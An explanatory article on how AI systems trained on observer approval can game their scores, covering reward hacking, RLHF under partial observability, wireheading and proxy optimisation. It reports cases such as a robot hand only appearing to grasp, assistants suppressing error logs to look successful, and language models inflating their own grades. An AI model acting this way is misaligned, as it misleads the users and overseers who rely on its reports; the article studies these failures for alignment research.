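# Observer dependence and narrow goal-seeking in AI systems: how to set a measurable goal and judge what it produced

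## What it means for an AI system to depend on its observers

Developers train many AI systems by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to raise the scores. Each score comes from an observer, meaning any person, program or other AI model whose reading of the system's behaviour sets its score, reward or approval. Because observers seldom see everything that happened, this training favours results that look right to them, which are usually but not always right.

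An early, clear example comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one in each pair that looked closer to the goal. The training software used these choices, rather than a written formula for grasping, to adjust the hand's behaviour towards what the person seemed to prefer. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand ended up between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

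The researchers wanted the system to hold a ball in its hand, but they measured people's approval of video clips and trained the system on that alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, notes that these people watched from only a single perspective. A hand hovering in front of the ball looked much the same to them as a hand gripping it, so both earned the same approval. Hovering also takes far less motor skill, so trial and error would presumably find it first.

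OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped viewers judge depth. OpenAI also described such systems as tricking their evaluators, but "tricking" suggests more than is needed to explain the hovering hand. A process that tries things and keeps whatever people approve of can produce that behavior without the system having any internal representation of a viewer.

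### The definition, and some other meanings

A system is observer-dependent if its training or success depends on what its observers perceive, not directly on the state of the world. One way to test for this is to imagine changing something in the world while everything the observers see stays the same. If the score would not change, then with respect to that thing, it depends only on the observers.

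*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the robot hand, also contains a small example of observer dependence that involves no exploit. The researchers trained simulated robots on standard tasks whose original scoring formulas penalise large torques, or twisting forces, at the joints. People watching a video cannot see torque directly, and the researchers removed the penalty because they judged it a poor stand-in for what viewers would prefer. They also sensibly told raters to judge only events they had witnessed in the clip, so strain on the joints could affect a verdict only by changing how the robot moved on screen.

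Observer dependence becomes a problem when the observer sees only part of what determines how much people value the outcome. Researchers call this partial observability. A program that scores a finished game of chess avoids this problem because its input is the whole board, which shows everything about the result.

Alignment research, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, has no settled definition of "observer dependence", and the term has other meanings elsewhere. In physics, *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) uses it for the idea that each observer has a unique environment to observe. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) concerns language models that change their tone when the context suggests an evaluation, and do so differently for human and AI evaluators. Whether a system has a goal matters for diagnosis, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*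 (2025) argues that the answer depends on who describes the system. jbkjr made a similar claim to alignment researchers in *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021).

### From a score to a behaviour

Suppose an AI assistant has to install a graphics driver on someone's computer. It issues commands and the computer responds. Afterwards, the user reads a log of the session and decides how well the assistant did, without inspecting the machine. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case of this kind, and the subject's basic terms are easy to apply to it.

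The assistant is a goal-seeking system in the loose sense that its developers trained it to choose actions that raise a number, called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which it picks its next command given what has happened so far. In reinforcement learning, the assistant tries actions and receives rewards, and an algorithm alters the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The measure, or proxy, is the quantity that somebody actually scores. Here the measure is the user's opinion of the log, while the intended outcome is a working driver.

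This does not imply that the finished assistant seeks reward, or that it collects as much as it could. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the term "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" for the common belief that a model trained on an objective will act to optimise it. Errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation all make this less likely. "Goal-seeking" is safest as a description of what the training pushes towards. Narrow goal-seeking means optimising one measure while disregarding anything it leaves out, such as the user's other software.

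Sometimes the reward comes from a grader, a program or model that automatically scores a system's output. The assistant's grader might search the log for error messages or try to load the driver. Both kinds of grader are observers and can be wrong, but loading the driver tests something much closer to what the user wants.

For many tasks nobody knows how to write a grader, because people can recognise a good result more easily than they can specify one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers a reward from people's choices between examples of behaviour. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts and produces recordings. People compare pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the policy trains on its predictions.

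The reward model assigns each clip a total, R, and converts two totals into the probability that a person will prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points to about 95. Training adjusts the totals until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. If people cannot tell two clips apart, they will split about evenly or call a tie, and training will give the clips equal totals. A gripping hand and a well-placed hovering hand therefore get the same reward, and collecting more comparisons through the same camera will not correct this.

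People judge very little of what the policy does. To teach a simulated robot to do backflips, OpenAI used about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The reward model replaced the person's judgment for nearly all of that experience, so it is also an observer, with its own gaps. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys.

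Chatbot developers use much the same method. According to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), human values and expectations are complex and hard to describe, so developers use a model that mimics human judgements instead of trying to describe them.

Lang and colleagues model the user in the driver example as someone who reads the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the session with the higher expected value under that belief. Suppose, for illustration, that a working driver is worth 10 to the user and a failed installation is worth 0. A log that shows an error is then worth 0. A log without errors could come from a working driver or from a failure that left no trace. If the user thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the driver works, the clean log is worth 6. An assistant whose installation has just failed can therefore raise the user's estimate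 from 0 to 6 by suppressing the error message, without fixing the driver.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where a given state of the world always produces the same observation. Even with unlimited comparisons, RLHF ranks highest the policy that maximises the value the human estimates from the observations. Two sessions with identical logs get the same value, even if different things happened on the machine. The gap between estimated and actual value would close if the human knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned about it perfectly, but the researchers call that case unrealistic.

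Suppressing the error message is an example of reward hacking, also called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define this in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

Often nobody observes what an AI system does, which is worse than having a partial view. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training cannot distinguish a policy that always follows a rule from one that follows it only when it might be observed, because training can draw only on behaviour that somebody or something scores.

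### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the general problem decades before anyone trained a neural network on human approval. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he wrote that people had better make sure "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they truly want, and not a colourful imitation of it. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the idea of alignment to this sentence, but omits its opening clause.

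Wiener was writing about machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once started, because the machines act so fast and irrevocably that nobody has the data to step in before the action is complete. He was already worried about what the operators could see, and he compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles may work well but send back no information about where his limbs are, so he cannot stand up. On this view, the power to stop a machine is of little use to someone who can't tell that it needs stopping.

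Wiener's own examples are about the purpose given to a machine. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and the unsalable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a learning machine prepares for war by playing war games whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants. Wiener thought such a machine could well produce a policy that wins on points at the expense of national survival.

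In these cases, unlike that of the robot hand, the problem is the choice of measure. The factory's count of bottles could be perfectly accurate and still be the wrong thing to maximise. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The people who trained the hand asked for the right thing but could not see whether they had got it, so a better camera would have helped them, though not the owner of the bottle factory.

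### Doing the wrong thing well

Machines also produce unwanted results when they break down or never learn the job, which is a different problem. When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Q*bert with real human feedback, it failed to learn to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. The agent played badly, and nobody looking at its results would have thought the training had worked.

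The boat that OpenAI trained on the racing game CoastRunners went wrong in the opposite way. The researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it reflected progress in the race. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, and it did not need to finish the course. Nothing had malfunctioned, but the policy had become very good at something nobody wanted. In the account that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, its score was on average 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

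Krakovna and colleagues attribute this kind of behaviour to the specification of the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They point out that for someone who is only testing algorithms, it is even a good sign, because the system has found a new way to reach the objective it was given. They also note that a weaker algorithm might never find the loophole, so correct specification can become more important as algorithms improve. Distinguishing incompetence from a faulty measure is therefore useful in practice, because better training will often fix incompetence but may make the results of a faulty measure worse.

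In the driver example, a user who judges a failed installation by its log gives a low score if the log shows an error and a high score if the log is clean. Training then discourages whatever led to the low score and reinforces whatever led to the high one. A clean log after a failed installation might also come from an innocent bug in the installer, and the user can't tell from a single session whether it did.

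An odd-looking solution may be a real achievement or an exploit, which meets the measured goal without producing the intended outcome. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played a move that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the exploits on one spectrum, and say that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. Somebody therefore has to say what outcome they intended, preferably before seeing the score.

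### The order of work

Whoever sets the assistant's goal or judges its results can take the questions roughly in the order they arise. Before any training, they need to list the observers (the user, any grader, any reward model) and how much of the machine each can see. They then choose a measure and decide how hard to optimise it, using what is known about past failures with automated scores, human judges and the models that imitate those judges. When the assistant gets a high score, someone has to check whether the driver works. If it doesn't, the harder question is whether the assistant was pursuing a clean log or just made a mistake, and the answer affects whether to change the objective, the observers or the training. The evidence behind these steps is uneven, and anyone relying on them needs to know where it is weak.

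## Listing the observers and what each can see

An AI system's actions lead to its score in three steps. The state of the world produces an observation, such as a log. The observer uses it to form a belief about what happened, and that belief determines the score. These steps are worth tracing for every observer because the remedy depends on where information gets lost. The user needs a better log if the current one omits an error, but a better log probably won't help much if the user misread a complete one.

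A scoring program contains an assumption, built in by its author, that functions like a belief, although the program has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. For example, a script that awards a point for a successful installation whenever the log contains no error message will keep doing so however often the installation has actually failed.

Some roboticists deliberately make a reward depend on an observer's belief. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) models a robot and a person who sees only part of what it does. The person assumes that the robot is pursuing some task, works out how such a robot would probably act, and revises her estimate of the situation after each observation. The robot has access to everything she sees, so it can plan for what she will conclude. One reward grows as her belief about the robot's objective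 gets closer to the truth, which favours robots that inform her. Another depends only on how unlikely she thinks it is that the robot is acting at random, so a robot could earn it just by looking purposeful. Approval scores are more like the second reward, since they rise when the observer thinks well of the result, whether or not she is right.

### Four common designs

Here is the chain applied to an assistant that installs a graphics driver, under four ways of producing its reward.

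| Design | Observer | What reaches it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | A formula | The few quantities its author included, such as the installer's exit code and the time taken | Everything else, such as damage to the user's other software |
| Reward model | People who compare logs, and a network that learns to predict their choices | The log | Whatever the log omits, and whatever the network failed to learn from the people |
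| Automated tests | A test program | The results of the checks it runs | Faults that no check exercises |
| Self-grading | The assistant itself | Its own record of the session | Mistakes it cannot recognise |

Anyone can read what the hand-written formula includes, so it seems the easiest of these to audit, but many of its inputs are reports from other observers. For example, an installer uses an exit code to report that it finished properly, so it also matters what the installer checks before it returns that code.

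According to Lang and colleagues' analysis, giving a reward model more information than the people had, such as the full record of commands, does not help by itself. The model learns from the choices of people who saw only the log, so with enough data it will give each full record the value they would have guessed from the log alone.

The main question for automated tests is which cases they cover. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) defines a test as a set of cases plus a rule for which replies to each case are acceptable. A pass is evidence about those cases, and anyone who concludes from it that the driver works in general is adding their own belief. For example, a program that loads the driver once cannot distinguish a driver that will survive a restart from one that won't.

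When an assistant grades its own work, it has the best view of any observer in the table because it issued the commands. But the score it gives may not match what it believes, since training will adjust the score like any other output.

### Apparent value and true value

Lang and colleagues turn the chain into a set of definitions. Let s be the complete history of a session, including anything the user never sees, and let G(s) be what that history is really worth to the user. Let O(s) be the log it produces. On reading a log o, the user gives each possible history s′ a probability B(s′ | o). The value that the user assigns to the session is the average over those possibilities:

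G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

A policy's true performance, J, is the average of G over all the sessions it produces. Its apparent performance, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over those sessions, and ordinary RLHF maximises J_obs.

The user can err in either direction on a given session, by an overestimation error E⁺ or an underestimation error E⁻:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

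E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors, not intentions, to define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent performance are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true performance are both lower.

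Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because giving people accurate information is usually good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour going through it in detail. The advisor ends up better informed, but most of the hour is wasted.

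The paper's central result, Theorem 4.5, is that RLHF under partial observability can fail only in these ways. The theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation, that people compare sessions by their estimated values (with some randomness), and that the supply of comparisons is unlimited. Under these assumptions, if a policy π_obs has the highest apparent performance but is not truly optimal, it shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly optimal policy π* that does not have the highest apparent performance.

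The proof is short. For any session, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over the sessions of a policy π gives

average E⁺(π) − average E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

By assumption, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs, and the left-hand side must be too. π_obs must therefore have more overestimation than π*, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower J is overjustification.

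The theorem does not establish how much harm either failure does, and it concerns the policies that are best by each standard, which real training may not reach. It also assumes that people choose more tidily than they really do. Lang and colleagues accept this, but they regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also show that people can't always fix the problem by answering differently. In one example, the best of three outcomes looks identical to another, and the action that aims for it occasionally leads to the third, which looks different. However people answer, training never prefers that action, because another action can reach the look-alike outcome, which earns the same reward, without ever leading to the third.

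Overestimation alone doesn't show that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the optimal policy looks better than it is, and another in which a poor policy looks worse than it is. Anyone judging a high score therefore has to ask whether it is inflated and what else the system could have done.

### A worked example

This simplified installation problem uses numbers invented for this reference. The assistant can attempt the installation, which succeeds half the time, or skip it. Success is worth 1 to the user, failure −1 and skipping 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the attempt. This lowers the value to the user by 0.2 whether or not the attempt succeeds, for example because a machine set up this way is harder to maintain.

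A successful installation always leaves a success message, and the user assumes that any such message came from a plain attempt. An empty log can mean that a failure was hidden or that the assistant skipped the step. The user gives the hidden failure a probability of p.

A plain attempt is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and the log shows which, so its real and apparent average values are both 0. An attempt with suppression is really worth 0.8 when it succeeds and −1.2 when it fails, an average of −0.2. The user values a success at 1. After a failure, the user sees an empty log and values the attempt at p × (−1.2), or −0.3 when p = 0.25. The attempt's apparent average value is therefore 0.35.

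| Option | True value | Apparent value | Apparent value at p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt with errors suppressed | −0.2 | 0.5 − 0.6p | 0.35 |
| Skip | 0 | −1.2p | −0.3 |

RLHF would therefore choose suppression, the only option with a negative true value. The user overestimates suppression by 0.2 when it succeeds and by 0.9 when it fails, an average of 0.55, so the user values it at 0.35 when its true value is −0.2. Compared with a plain attempt, this is deceptive inflation. Compared with skipping, it is also overjustification, because the user underestimates skipping by 0.3 and the assistant gives up 0.2 of true value to avoid that underestimate.

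Suppression looks better than a plain attempt when 0.5 − 0.6p is above 0, that is, when p is below 5/6. Training therefore stops favouring hidden failures only when the user is more than 83 per cent sure that an empty log hides a failure. A user whose previous assistants were honest is unlikely to be that sure. In general, the threshold is the penalty for a visible failure divided by the penalty for a hidden one. Lang and colleagues derive the same rule for an assistant that installs CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. They set the penalty for a failed attempt at 5 and the extra penalty for hiding it at r, which gives a threshold of 5/(5 + r). When they varied r and the user's suspicion in simulated training, the learned behaviour switched exactly at this threshold.

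A user's suspicion can also lead training to the wrong choice. Suppose the installation succeeds only 40 per cent of the time, so a plain attempt is worth −0.2 and the right choice is to skip it. A wary user with p = 0.9 values the empty log left by skipping at −1.08. Suppression appears to be worth about −0.25 and a plain attempt −0.2, so training picks the plain attempt. The assistant then tries an installation that isn't worth trying, because the user would suspect it of hiding a failure if it skipped. No value of p makes skipping look best here, since skipping always leaves an empty log, while an attempt with suppression leaves one only when it fails.

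An assistant can benefit from a silent log without suppressing anything. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, it has to install NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, and the default settings log only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. If the user is trusting enough to take an empty log as a sign of success, the policy that looks best is never to try the installation. With a distrustful user, the assistant looks best if it turns on long, detailed logs, even though the user would rather not see them.

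### When the training software knows what the observer saw

Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF treats people's choices as judgments of everything that happened. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes how much the software could learn about what the user values if it were given exactly which log the user had read and what the user believed after reading it.

We can infer from the user's choices how much each log is worth to them, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. But a log's worth is an average over the histories that might have produced it, and different sets of values can have the same average. In the worked example, suppose the user now thinks that a success message is equally likely to follow a plain attempt or one with suppression. The true values, 1 for the plain attempt and 0.8 for the one with suppression, average 0.9. So do 0 and 1.8, or −9 and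 10.8. The user would make the same choices in all these cases, so no amount of data can rule out the wrong values. If the software settled on 0 and 1.8, it would favour suppression even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs.

Under the full theorem, a candidate for G fits the choices if and only if it equals the true G plus a constant plus a function with two properties. The function must average to zero for every possible log under the user's beliefs, and, like G, it must be a sum of rewards for the individual states that a session passes through. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity. Sometimes this set contains only the zero function, and then the choices determine G except for the constant, which doesn't matter. This is true of the NumPy problem, where the only confusing log could mean that the assistant installed NumPy silently or that it stopped after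 installing Python. The other logs determine the value of stopping, and the value of a silent installation then follows from the average for the confusing log.

Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated user. They trained a reward model on the user's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of histories, then computed the best policy for that reward model. They did this once with standard RLHF and once with software that was given the user's beliefs.

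| Task and chance of success | User's reading of a silent log | Standard RLHF | With the user's beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Suppresses errors | Suppresses errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Makes a plain attempt | Stops without trying (optimal) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Stops without trying | Installs with default logs (optimal) |
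| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Installs with detailed logs | Installs with default logs (optimal) |

Modelling the observer led to the optimal policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF did so in none. The theory predicts ambiguity in the case that still failed. It also predicts ambiguity in the other CUDA case, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck, so the theory accounts for two of the three improvements. The simulation also supplied a complete table of the user's beliefs. Nobody has such a table for a real person, so any training method built on this idea would have to work without one.

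In the CUDA case that came out well, the user underestimates the optimal policy by 5.4 points. Someone who compared the two methods using this user's ratings would conclude that modelling the observer had made the assistant worse.

### What a judge cannot tell apart

Mahran states the underlying limit for any judge, human or machine. Inputs that the judge cannot tell apart belong to the same class, and anything the judge computes from what it perceives, including a verdict, must be the same for every input in a class.

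A judge's verdict depends only on what the judge perceives, so two inputs that look the same to the judge get the same verdict. This is close to restating the definition, and it relies on the simplification that the judge carries no memories from one case to the next and that any random seed is part of the input. Even if the user spends an hour on an empty log, the verdict cannot depend on whether the assistant hid a failure or skipped the step. Similarly, more careful instructions to a judge model can help only if they make it notice a difference in what it reads.

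Therefore, if two cases call for different verdicts and the judge cannot tell them apart, we know in advance that it will be wrong about at least one of them. Telling them apart does not guarantee correct verdicts, because the judge may still draw the wrong conclusion from the difference.

According to Mahran, a new observer adds something if and only if it can separate at least one pair of cases that none of the existing observers can. A group whose members have different blind spots can therefore distinguish more cases than its best member. Asking the same judge model several times may average out noise in its answers, but it does not enable the model to draw new distinctions. Different judge models with similar blind spots add little. Mahran cites a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that a judge model scores another model higher when that model's mistakes resemble its own. Mahran's explanation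 is that a judge cannot detect an error that it would make itself.

A second observer helps if it can distinguish the cases that the first one confuses. If the user cannot tell a working driver from a silent failure, a program that tries to load the driver can. In the worked example, the user confuses a hidden failure with a skipped step. The same program would be useless there, because both leave the machine without a driver. A record of the commands, kept somewhere the assistant cannot edit, would distinguish them. With that record, the user would value suppression at −0.2, its true value, and training would stop favouring it.

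The condition covers only what the observers could collectively distinguish. Someone still has to make the score reflect those differences. If the developer averages the opinion of a user who reads only the log with that of a user who reads both the log and the command record, the first opinion will weaken the second's effect on the score.

### Systems that act on the observation channel

Lang and colleagues assume that what the user sees depends only on the state of the world. To account for suppression, they treat a hidden failure and a visible failure as different states. They deliberately leave out systems that report their own results directly, such as an AI that manages someone's assets and tells her they are growing when they are not. Such a system can write the log the user reads, so the log need not reflect the state of the machine at all.

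In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent alter its own observations. If the agent reads its reward from those observations, it can use the box to get the maximum reward without doing anything else. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) cites Ring and Orseau for the worry that a very capable system might short-circuit its reward signal this way, and describes it as an extreme instance of Goodhart's law.

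In 2017 Everitt and other colleagues generalized the problem to corrupted reward, where the number that reaches the agent may differ from the reward its designers intended. Either tampering or a faulty sensor can cause the difference. An agent that receives only the number is in the same position as Mahran's judge, because it cannot tell a state with a high true reward from one where the number is high by mistake.

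Everitt and Hutter also offer a way to measure such a mismatch. They take the absolute difference between the value that the agent's goal assigns to a history and the value that its designers would assign, and average it over the histories that the agent's own behaviour brings about. Because this average depends on the agent's behaviour, a reward can match the designers' wishes almost everywhere and still be badly misaligned for a policy that spends its time in the few places where the two differ. Checking a reward on ordinary behaviour before training can miss this.

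Africa and Ting (2026) examine the question in existing systems in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The term comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes. Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is the best way to maximize reward under three conditions. Some action must always give the maximum reward of 1, the agent must be able to take it in every state, and working on the task must never give an average reward above some r less than 1. An agent that always takes this action gets the maximum reward at every step. Each step spent on the task instead loses at least 1 − r on average, and no later reward can make up for the loss, so the result holds however much weight the agent gives to the future.

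The conditions do nearly all the work in this proof, and it says what the best policy would be, not whether a training run would find it. Africa and Ting therefore tried it on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, or summarise a news article in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used 100 examples of a task, under one of three conditions:

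- In the Control condition, the reward came from an external check of the answer, and the model gave no grade.
- In the Honest condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer, but the reward still came from the external check.
- In the Selfgrade condition, the model did the same, and its grade was the reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them comes from the link between grade and reward. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

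Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, it was about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, it was about 0.55 for summaries, and close to zero or negative for film reviews and arithmetic. They suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous, because the expected reward for honest work is then lower. Manipulation did not always replace doing the task, since Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

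The external check on the summaries was ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. ROUGE is therefore also an observer, with a limited view of quality on this task. Some of the 0.55 in the Honest condition may reflect a mismatch between two scales rather than overconfidence. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both used the same check, although some of the extra inflation may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

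The experiment supports keeping a model's opinion of its own work out of its reward, at least for models of this size and for tampering as simple as writing down a high number. Africa and Ting are less confident about models that are more aware of their situation. Such a model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if people use them to decide whether to deploy it or which data to train on next. A developer who chooses between trained models by their self-assigned grades is also selecting for high grades, even if the reward formula leaves them out.

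## Choosing a measure and deciding how hard to optimise it

Better observers are little use if they score the wrong thing, as Wiener's factory owner did. Anyone who sets a goal for an AI system has to decide what to measure and how hard the system should optimise it. These decisions depend on each other, because a crude measure that can do a lot of good when optimised lightly can also do a lot of harm when optimised hard.

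### What the measure leaves out

Suppose an AI system runs a company's help desk and has ten hours of staff time to allocate each day. It assigns q hours to answering customers and w hours to fixing the faults they complain about. The value to the company is √q + √w, so the first hour on either job is worth more than the tenth. The company scores the system on q alone, because time spent answering customers is easy to record.

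| Hours answering (q, the score) | Hours fixing (w) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, more answering adds value at a rate of 0.5 an hour, while the lost repairs subtract only about 0.17 an hour. The two rates are equal at an even split, and beyond it each hour moved does more harm than good. The score rises by one for every hour moved, both before and after this turning point, so a manager can't detect the turning point from the score. A manager who tested the measure early on would have found that it worked.

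Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the general version. In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about. True utility rises with each attribute, but so does resource use, which has a fixed limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The designer can include only some attributes in the measure, and the machine raises the measure step by step until no further increase is possible.

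They prove (Theorem 1) that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute the measure omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly, put the freed resources into a measured one and get a higher score, so the state would not have been final.

That is not always a disaster, but Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it becomes one. The first is compactness. For any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit, ignoring the lower limits on attributes, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, nobody can keep trading one attribute for another forever without reaching a state that is bad or exceeds the resource limit. Diminishing returns tend to produce this. The second condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete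 measure eventually pushes utility below any chosen level, whichever optimisation algorithm is used. In the help desk example, repairs cannot fall below zero hours, so the damage stops at 3.16.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers can include two of these in the measure, and whichever two they pick, further optimisation eventually leaves them worse off than when they started. Reviewers raised a concern about how well such results apply to current real-world settings (NeurIPS meta-review, 2020).

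In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is too weak because it does not guarantee any loss by itself. If the help desk starts with two hours on each job and six hours idle, value to the company rises from 2.83 to 3.16 even though the system abandons repairs. He argues that compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor, and surely a measure can fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

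Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the measure then leads to a state worse than the present one. The help desk meets this condition if it starts at (1, 9), because no schedule without repairs is worth more than 3.16. This version is also much less demanding to apply, because people only have to rank states, not put numbers on them. For each thing a proposed measure omits, they can ask whether any score would make up for losing it completely. If the answer is no, the measure may still be useful, but nobody should maximise it without limit.

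#### Choosing what to include

If a measure can cover only a few attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 suggests which to choose. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra cost. Measuring the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement for small changes, as long as the machine doesn't waste resources. The guarantee lapses when different attributes become the most sensitive, so the designer has to revise the measure as conditions change, and the machine must change the world slowly enough for people to keep up. For example, the company is right to score answering at (1, 9), but at (5, 5) it should stop or switch.

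Another option is to let the machine raise the measure only if it leaves everything else unchanged. If the help desk starts at (2, 2) and has to keep two hours of repairs, it ends at (8, 2) with a value of 4.24, compared with 3.16 without the constraint. Neth objects that both remedies require people to measure what they could not measure in the first place. You can't easily hold an attribute constant if you can't see it, and calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function. I expect partial versions to be more practical, such as a fixed minimum for the few omitted things that people can check occasionally.

 

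Measures fail in ways other than omission. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) summarises three types of failure that Pan and colleagues distinguished in 2022. A measure can give the right things the wrong weights, use a different quantity to stand for the same concept, or cover only part of the domain. Pan and colleagues built flawed measures for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

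A measure can also suit the operator perfectly and still omit what matters to everyone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, give the example of a developer whose recommender maximises engagement on a social network. He finds that it greatly increases political polarisation, and he changes nothing. Which attributes someone lists as omitted therefore depends on whose values they consider.

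### Measures that nobody can hack

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for a simplified measure that is safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a measure hackable if some policy A has a higher score than another policy B but a lower true value. If no such pair exists, raising the score can never lower the true value.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value and a value under the measure, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

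| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Measure | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen alone |

The measure can leave out one room here without harm, but not two. It can also safely ignore differences between the rooms until one becomes worth more than the other two combined. It's hard to tell from the measure alone whether such a simplification is harmless.

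Even the safe measures stop being safe if the robot can act at random. In the first row, for example, a robot that cleans the attic 60 per cent of the time and nothing else has an average score and an average true value of 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time has a lower average score, 0.5, but a higher average true value, 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system can choose from all policies, including random ones, a measure is unhackable (raising it never lowers the true reward) only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equal. A policy's value is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy earns it. If these frequencies can vary freely, then unless one of those conditions holds, some small change raises the measured total and lowers the true one. Considering only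 policies that already score well doesn't help, because they too can vary slightly in every direction.

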